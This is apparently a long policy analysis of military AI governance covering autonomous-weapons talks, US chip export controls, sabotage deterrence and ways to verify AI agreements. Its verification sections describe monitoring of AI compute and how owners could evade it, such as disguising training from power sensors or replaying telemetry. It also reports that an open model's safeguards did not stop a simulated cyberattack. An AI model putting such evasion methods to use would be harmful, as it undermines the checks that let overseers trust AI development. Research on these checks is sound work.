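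Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The new mandate is to write an instrument, whereas the old one was to formulate elements of it. That is progress, but less than the Swiss statement suggests, because the United States or Russia can still refuse a binding text in 2028. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

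### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also made non-binding promises outside the CCW. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague the same month, and both the United States and China endorsed the first summit's statement. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, signed the second summit's statement in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. The United States says in Geneva that it prefers voluntary rules, and its refusal to sign in Spain makes that position less convincing.

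### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one themselves, as opponents of landmines did. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada invited willing governments to complete a treaty within a year. They negotiated it in Oslo in 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and rejected a US request for an exception for Korea. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined.

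Some states outside the treaty changed their conduct, but it is hard to tell how much the treaty influenced them. The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed. In 2014 China said that it had fewer than 5 million mines, compared with earlier outside estimates of 110 million, though it may just have been scrapping old stock. Legal trade in these mines has almost ended. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, that the treaty influenced states that never joined.

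This restraint has not held up well in war. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale since 2022, and in November 2024 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine American mines. The record on cluster munitions is similar. Textron, the last American company to make them, stopped in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate, even though the United States had not joined the 2008 ban. In 2023 the United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions from its stocks.

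The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and none is known to have given up a warhead because of it. Such treaties seem to influence states that haven't joined mainly when the weapon matters little to them. Armies now value autonomous drones more than most valued landmines in the 1990s. Public opinion is also harder to turn against these drones, because the wreckage may not show whether a pilot or a computer chose the target.

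A treaty among willing states would probably affect the arms trade most. If 100 governments promised not to buy weapons that find and attack people on their own, exporters would have a reason to design ones that do not, and banks might avoid companies that sell those that do. The treaty would have little direct effect on what the American, Chinese and Russian armies build for themselves. States that feel threatened by Russia might not join, since five of them have just left the landmine treaty.

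Løvold thinks governments that are serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. They could do so without abandoning it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel rejected the separate landmine ban, but all five accepted the CCW's weaker rules on mines.

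## US export controls on AI chips

A government that doubts an agreement would hold can try to deny its rival the means of building a weapon. The United States has taken this approach to China since October 2022 by restricting sales of the chips used to train and run large AI models. It has tightened the rules, relaxed them and tightened them again. The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

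### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set over the internet, but chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. TSMC and ASML rely on American technology, which gives the US government leverage over them too.

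Each generation of models has also needed more chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says training GPT-4 took about 25,000 and reports estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. A smuggler can hide 25,000 chips far more easily than several million, so controls should work better as models grow, unless developers get the same results with less computing power.

### From the first rule to the H200

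The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) required licences to export advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for making advanced chips to China. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese plants make such chips. Officials would reject most applications by default. The rule also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC could not replace the lost supply.

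BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It restricted sales to the whole country because China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, which makes it hard to tell who will end up using a chip.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits, and BIS then moved the limits. The table shows the main steps.

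| Date | Change | Best Nvidia chips China could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that are both powerful and quick to exchange data | A800 and H800, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Limits based on processing power alone | H20, a much weaker chip |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, which officials began granting that summer | None at first, then the H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200, with a licence |
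| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | H200, with a licence |

BIS measures a chip's power by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800, so the January change let China apply for a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do.

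Bessent told CNBC in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from Chinese companies because China was building its own chips, AsiaOne reported.

The Biden administration had planned much wider controls in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including the category for model weights. American export law now has no standing category for AI models, although the government used a special directive against Anthropic's models in June.

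### Renting and smuggling

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them legally in a third country such as Malaysia. US officials began to examine the practice after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc 2026). Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, as *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero 2026) explains.

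The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million on BIS's scale, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The largest training clusters have 100,000 chips or more, so the rule would cover any serious attempt to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

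Smuggling is harder to measure. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even the central figure is several times the number of chips used to train GPT-4. The best-known current case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Commerce blacklisted the company on 23 November. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that Commerce had stalled that step for months, so weak enforcement in Washington has probably helped smugglers as much as their own skill.

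### China's hold over minerals

China responded in July 2023 by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, minor metals that chipmakers need. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, which also goes into military radars. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of missiles, aircraft and electric cars. Some car factories outside China soon had to stop work.

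In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and in October China greatly widened its controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its new measure for a year. The American suspension ran until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. China's position is probably easier to erode, because other countries know how to refine these metals and mainly need time and money to do it, while no other company has yet matched ASML's best chipmaking machines. But Beijing can apply pressure faster, because a shortage of rare-earth magnets stops a factory within weeks, whereas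 a shortage of chips slows a laboratory over years.

### The gap in models

In early December 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests in late October, and that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old tests but 12th on the new ones.

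Other measurements give the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months, but CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of about 3% in October. A small percentage gap like this can correspond to a lag of several months, because scores bunch together when most models can do most of a test.

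American models are still far ahead at hacking, but their lead no longer keeps dangerous abilities in American hands. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated attack, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3, which anyone can download, finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

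It is unclear how much of the lag is due to the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and he had no reason to make American policy look effective. But the lag has varied widely while the controls have been in force, and Chinese companies have made up for part of it with more efficient training. American companies have also been trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, which could slow Chinese developers whatever chips they have.

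### The gap in chips

David Feith, who supports the controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of China's Huawei and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. Of China's total, 2.7 million, or nearly 60%, would be weakened Nvidia models that Washington had allowed, and 1.9 million would be Huawei's.

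China makes advanced chips with older equipment by printing each layer in several passes, which is slow and produces more defective chips. Huawei was reportedly testing a chipmaking machine like ASML's and hoped to use it for mass production in 2027. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

Rhodium estimated the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies in 2030 under two American policies. Under the first, Chinese companies could rent computing power through large American cloud companies. Under the second, Washington would enforce the controls strictly and withdraw the H200 licences.

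| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

On these estimates, strict controls would give the United States at least as large a lead in computing power by 2030 as regulated access would, even if they push China to build its own chip industry, as opponents say. If strict controls made rapid growth in that industry certain, the United States would still have five times as much computing power as China, which is the most it could expect from regulated access. The opponents' objection is stronger for the years after 2030, when a China with its own chip industry could ignore American controls.

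### Whether the controls reach weapons

More computing power does not translate directly into better weapons. Controls aimed at data centres do not affect the cheap computers in Russia's autonomous drones, and they do not stop an army from downloading a finished model and running it on a few servers. In January 2024 Reuters found from public tenders that Chinese military bodies and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips, and small batches are enough for many such uses.

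The controls should matter most where a military needs the best model or wants to run many agents at once, as in cyber operations or the analysis of satellite images. The United States used a leading language model in its campaign against Iran. The public evidence on China consists mostly of tenders, journal articles and exhibitions, which are better evidence of intentions than of equipment in service. It does not yet show that the Chinese military lacks a particular weapon because of the controls.

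### The case for keeping a lead

In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He also said that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities", as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) records. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which opposes the policy, traces the next two years of rules to this speech.

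Supporters of export controls think the case for them has grown stronger because AI now helps build better AI. A country with more chips can run more of this research at once, so its lead might compound until nobody could catch up. Supporters believe that an authoritarian rival must not gain such a lead first, and that being ahead would protect the United States better than any promise from Beijing.

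Some of them also want a lead for the sake of safety. Rhodium describes the argument of Anthropic and others that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. American laboratories could spend six months on testing and still be ahead if their lead were eight months, but not if it were two. This is a serious reason for controls even for people who fear an arms race, but it depends on the leader using the time for safety.

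Huang and his allies argue that the US should sell China more chips to keep it dependent on American technology. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) adds that American chipmakers need the revenue from foreign sales to pay for their next products. The small number of H200 orders weakens the first argument, since Beijing seems unwilling to remain dependent even when Washington allows the sales.

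### Containment, as Beijing sees it

Xi said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. Chinese officials regard the chip controls as part of that effort. The restrictions cover the whole country, so a hospital or university needs the same licence as an arms maker. American politicians also speak openly of staying ahead in AI as a whole.

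The text of the 2022 rule gives the Chinese view some support. BIS justified the rule partly by quoting an American intelligence assessment that China was building nuclear missiles more likely to survive an attack, so that it could retaliate. The United States has had such a second-strike force for decades. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to keep China's deterrent vulnerable, and would then have less reason to trust American proposals on AI and nuclear command.

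### Asking for help while denying access

Researchers writing in The Strategist in 2023 distinguished two meanings of containment: the Cold War policy of holding back a rival state, and keeping a dangerous technology from anyone who would misuse it. The second needs China's help, because China also builds and gives away capable models. The researchers doubted that Washington could pursue both.

So far, export controls and diplomacy with China have coexisted better than expected. China held AI talks in Geneva and agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons while the controls were in force, and Xi met Trump as planned on the day the remote-access rule took effect. But Beijing gave up very little by taking these steps. Chinese companies would have to give up much more under an agreement to test models before releasing their weights, and nobody knows whether China would accept one from a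 government that restricts its access to chips.

One answer is that controls give Washington something to trade. Suppose China would gain 10 points from access to American chips and lose 6 by accepting a limit on some military use of AI. Beijing would gain from the exchange. But if access loses 2 points of value each year as Chinese chips improve, access would be worth only 4 points after three years, and Beijing would refuse. A government that plans to bargain with the controls should therefore do so early.

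The United States has not used its chip export controls this way. The published conditions for H200 licences concern American supply, testing and the people who use the chips, and require nothing of the Chinese government. In the clearest trade so far, in autumn 2025, each country suspended an export control in return for the other doing the same. China's threat to restrict rare earth exports got a new American rule suspended within weeks, which showed that China has bargaining power as well.

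Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that trading export controls for an AI safety treaty would be unwise because governments can hide software and reliable verification is nearly impossible. He also writes that the controls have long failed. These claims are in tension, since Washington would lose little by giving up controls that do not work. Ferguson, who invests in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, still identifies a real problem, which is that China could break its promise after receiving the chips, when the United States could not take them back. Licensing the chips in yearly batches would limit the loss, and inspectors could count the chips as one way of checking the deal.

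### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to manage the rivalry in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led Scale AI at the time. They expect that if a state came close to building AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they might fear being dominated or fear an AI that nobody controls. If every government expects this, none gains by trying to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

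Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the centre itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and fragile. They recommend that governments explain in advance what they would attack and why, build data centres away from cities, and keep advanced chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. The idea is attractive because it requires neither trust nor a treaty.

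Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody can see, MAIM requires a government to strike first, before the dangerous AI exists, and to judge the moment correctly. Rhodium describes AI's growing role in building its own successors as a spectrum without a single threshold, so two governments could easily disagree about when a rival had gone too far.

CSIS warns that China could hide a computing cluster's power use within the normal consumption of an aluminium smelter, and that the United States might discover a major Chinese advance only one or two years after it happened. That delay would be longer than the lead American models have over Chinese ones, which is less than a year.

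Sabotage may only cause delay. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places. If a saboteur has an 80% chance of disabling each of six sites, independently of the others, its chance of disabling all six is 26%. Bombing the sites would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear-armed state, and even a cyberattack could spread to the banks and hospitals that share a data centre. The victim might also mistake a runaway AI agent for sabotage, or sabotage for a runaway agent.

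Strict chip controls would make this kind of deterrence less stable. Rhodium estimates that such controls could give the United States 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027. As China falls further behind, it has less to lose from attacks on data centres and more to fear from an American breakthrough.

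## How an agreement on military AI could be checked

A government that gives up a weapon by agreement needs to know that its rival has done the same, whereas it can restrict the rival's chips or threaten its data centres without trusting it. During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials used satellites to count missile silos and radar to follow test flights. Nobody has yet found an equally good way to check what a weapon's software does.

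### Why missiles are easier to check

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. No such measurement exists for AI, because researchers cannot yet understand a neural network's inner workings well enough to prove what it will do.

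A drone that locks on to a target its pilot has marked can have the same camera, computer and wings as one that searches for its own targets. Farmers and film crews fly similar drones. A state could also pass an inspection and change the software after the inspectors leave. CNAS points out that changing software is far quicker than building missiles and can be done across a whole fleet at once.

A slow violation is easier to catch because the other side has more time to notice it. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of catching a violation in any month. A missile programme that takes a year then has a 72% chance of being discovered before it is finished (1 − 0.9¹²). For an update that takes one night, the chance is less than half a per cent.

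### Two theories of when checking works

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to arms limits, even when these would save both sides money, because inspections can reveal too much. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, they argue, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

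Monitoring therefore has to be close enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. In their model, two states can always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether the state is complying. A tool that checks one rule and reveals nothing more would therefore be very valuable.

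Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction, but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and the cases are stronger evidence that the problem is common than that it is the main reason arms control fails.

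According to a second theory, published in 2023, an agreement on technology with both civilian and military uses needs more checking when outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart. That checking would also expose more unrelated secrets if the technology is widely embedded in armies and businesses. Prospects for an agreement are worst when both conditions hold. In a survey of 24 weapons technologies, cyber weapons, modern drones and space weapons since 1970 all fell into this "dead zone", where states reached almost no agreements. The exception was the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspections.

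Nuclear technology has only one of the two problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But few such plants exist, and inspectors who visit them learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, so states have accepted close inspection.

The theory implies that AI as a whole belongs in the dead zone. But military AI includes several technologies, and the two tests give different results for them.

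| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | What else might an inspector learn? | Outlook for a checked limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Often for large ones, seldom for small ones | How the army builds and uses other drones | Poor for autonomy, better for size or payload |
| Targeting software | No, it runs on ordinary servers | Intelligence sources and war plans | Very poor |
| Cyber tools | No, defenders use many of the same tools | Flaws that the rival could repair or exploit | Very poor |
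| Large training runs | They can see the building but not the purpose | Mainly company secrets | Moderate |

An inspector who saw enough of Maven to judge how officers choose targets would also learn much of what the United States knows about its enemies, because the system combines so many intelligence sources. Large training runs are closer to the nuclear case. The same run can produce an office assistant and a hacking agent, but it requires thousands of chips running for several months, usually in a few large buildings.

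### How likely detection must be

Suppose a state gets 4 if both sides keep an agreement and 5 if it cheats without being caught. If the other side catches it and starts to build the weapon too, it gets 2. If the probability of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, or 5 − 3*d*. This is less than 4 when *d* is greater than one third, so monitoring can deter cheating even if it misses most violations.

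If cheating unseen is worth *g* instead of 5, the threshold becomes (*g* − 4)/(*g* − 2).

| Value of cheating unseen | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 67% |
| 12 | 80% |
| 22 | 90% |

A larger military gain from cheating thus requires closer monitoring, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. They argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. A heavier penalty reduces the monitoring needed. If a state that would get 5 from undetected cheating gets 0 when caught, the threshold falls from one third to one fifth.

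Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. If each has a 20% chance of catching a violation and they are independent, three together have a 49% chance and five have a 67% chance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six such methods for rules on large-scale AI, three that use technology and three that rely on people. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a government that controls the buildings, the staff and the police may be able to defeat several methods at once.

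### Counting chips and data centres

Counting chips shows how much computing power a country has and where it is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could begin at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They favour tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres, because few factories can make the best chips and developers may be able to spread one training run over many small sites.

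New chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a question and measures how long the signed answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. But the signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), today's AI chips are probably not secure enough to resist an attack by a state.

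The simplest way to defeat a count of chips is to hide some before it starts. Smugglers have already brought many chips into China, which also makes its own, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories and years of the factories' records.

Counting is also a poor way to monitor weapons, because autonomous drones and finished models need little computing power to run. A limit on large training runs could slow the development of more capable models, but it would not show how an army uses the models it already has.

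### Devices that record what chips compute

Inspectors also need to know whether the chips they have counted are doing what their owner declared. A chip already records its power use, temperature and data traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used such readings to recognise training with about 98% accuracy on nine types of chip, but the most effective way of disguising training cut detection to 43%. The readings also come from the owner's software, so a dishonest owner could replay old ones.

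A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell apart training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Of the four ways they tried to disguise training, the most effective changed only a small part of the model at a time and mixed this with ordinary use. It cut detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when training updates the model brought detection back to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

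*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reverses the method by training the detector only on permitted work. The detector raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to guess how a cheat might disguise training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

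Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's used a very small model. At the same rate of false alarms, a data centre with 100,000 chips and a probe on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. The detector can also fail without warning. When Kimpson mixed about 5% training into the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed the hardest disguise but still appeared to be working normally. Inspectors would have to watch those recordings being made and regularly test the detector with hidden training runs of their own.

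Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy a calculation needs depends on the data, the number format and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an owner could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the declared capacity of an Nvidia A100. If inspectors can re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the owner could hide at most 5.9%. If that limit held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the owner could still hide the work of 5,900 of them.

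Another approach is to monitor the data traffic on the cables that enter and leave the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that computes hashes of all this traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data is altered but can't be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors keep the hashes and later pick some at random. The owner must then produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computer checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Optical splitters let the owner confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, so the design meets Coe and Vaynman's second requirement unusually well.

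Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it, although they think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would not detect a second, secret data centre or a disk carried out of the building. None of these devices can show what a model is being trained for. A chip probably draws current in much the same way whether it is training a model to find tanks in satellite pictures or tumours in scans.

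### Logs that show who approved a strike

Checking a rule that a person must approve each strike requires a record of officers' decisions. An army could log each decision with the target, the software's recommendation, the officer's signature, the time and the hash of the previous entry. If anyone later changed an entry, the hashes after it would no longer match. The army could send its rival the latest hash every day without revealing any targets.

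Such a log could show that an approval existed before the strike and that nobody had edited the record. It could also show whether the officer took 20 seconds or 20 minutes to approve it, which a promise of human control doesn't specify. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related method for companies' AI services, in which customers repeat part of a computation to check the recorded result. Investigators could similarly rerun a drone's software on its stored camera images to see whether it picks the same target.

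The cryptography is well established, but no two rival armed forces are known to have tried such a log. An army could defeat it by having software add the officer's signature, by making officers approve everything without looking, or by leaving some weapons out of the system. Leaving weapons out is risky because the victim of a strike knows that it happened and can ask for its log entry.

Letting outsiders inspect the logs would be harder than keeping them. Suppose 1% of the American strikes on Iran went ahead without an officer's genuine approval. An investigator who examined 300 of the strikes at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. But the logs would also reveal how the United States finds its targets, and no government would show them to an enemy during a war. An army might release them years later or show them to a neutral body. For now, they would be more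 useful to a country's own courts and legislature than to its rival.

### Inspections of weapons and models

Inspectors can check a weapon's physical features much better than its software. If an agreement required every armed drone to carry a radio link, which Russia's autonomous Molniya drones lacked, inspectors could look for one. But an army could remove the antenna before a battle or program the drone to ignore the link.

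CNAS suggests limiting features that are hard to change, such as size, range or payload, instead of software. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, however simple. Cold War treaties likewise banned whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. But such a ban would also cover drones controlled by a pilot, which few armies would accept after the war in Ukraine.

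A device that stays on the weapon could also alert inspectors when the weapon's software changes. This would cover the time between inspections, but CNAS warns that an ordinary repair on the eve of a war could look like a violation. Engineers could instead store the permitted code in memory that nobody can rewrite. Neither side could then fix faults in the code, which is a serious drawback when the enemy changes its jamming and camouflage every few weeks.

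Inspectors could also test a large model before its release. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, where inspectors would see the results but not the model, and the owner would not see the test questions. The owner might still submit a harmless model and use another, so inspectors would need to confirm that the tested model is the one in service. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this technique soon but doubt that existing chips can keep out a determined state. They think that most technical methods need years of development and that physical access can often replace them in the meantime.

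### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can report things that no sensor measures, including what a system is for. A large AI project relies on researchers, chip suppliers and cooling technicians, any of whom may talk. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. These methods need little new technology and have a long history, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

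If each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and one known to 50 has about a 5% chance. A secret training run may need the larger group, while a change to a drone's software needs only a few programmers. Governments can also make exposure less likely by frightening their staff or splitting the work so that few people understand all of it. This is easier in China, where the state controls the press, than in the United States.

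Iraq shows how this method can succeed and fail. Much of its hidden weapons work came to light in 1995 only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002 American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things, they wrongly concluded that the programmes still existed. Any government that expects cheating may make the same mistake and take a lack of evidence as a sign that the other side is hiding its work well.

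### Whether AI can be verified at all

Sceptics can accept all these methods and still doubt that rivals will use them. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, compares AI with earlier technologies that do no physical damage by themselves, such as computer networks and industrial automation. States have made only informal arrangements for these, whereas they have written binding treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons. She expects advanced AI to be covered only by informal arrangements too. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues more broadly that no meaningful arms control agreement is possible because the United States wants to preserve the present order and its rivals want to change it.

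The technical evidence partly supports the sceptics. So far, researchers have tested devices only for checking large computing projects, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware methods until much more research is done. Nobody has demonstrated a check that a rival would accept for targeting software or cyber tools, the military uses of AI that matter most today.

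But Trachtenberg's argument is too broad, since the United States and the Soviet Union wanted opposite things and still destroyed whole classes of missile under inspection. Dumbacher's comparison is stronger, though it gives more reason to expect weak agreements than none at all. CNAS lists several limits that worked for a time without any formal verification, including the 1922 treaty on battleships and the 1925 ban on using poison gas. States kept to the battleship treaty while they could see each other's ships, and to the gas ban mostly because they feared retaliation.

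Some promises about AI need little checking because breaking them would bring little gain. If undetected cheating is worth no more than 4 in the calculation above, the required chance of detection is zero. The US–Chinese promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches is probably one of these. Neither government could inspect the other's command system, but neither has much reason to hand the decision to a machine, unless it comes to value the extra credibility of automatic retaliation.

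Other promises concern behaviour that the other side can see. Two navies could agree how far apart their uncrewed ships must stay, and each navy could measure the distance without knowing how the software works. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding cannot be checked this way, because an attack looks the same from outside whether or not a person ordered it. Under rules on visible behaviour, a state also learns of a breach only after it has happened. That is acceptable when a drone ship comes too close, but not when the breach starts a war.
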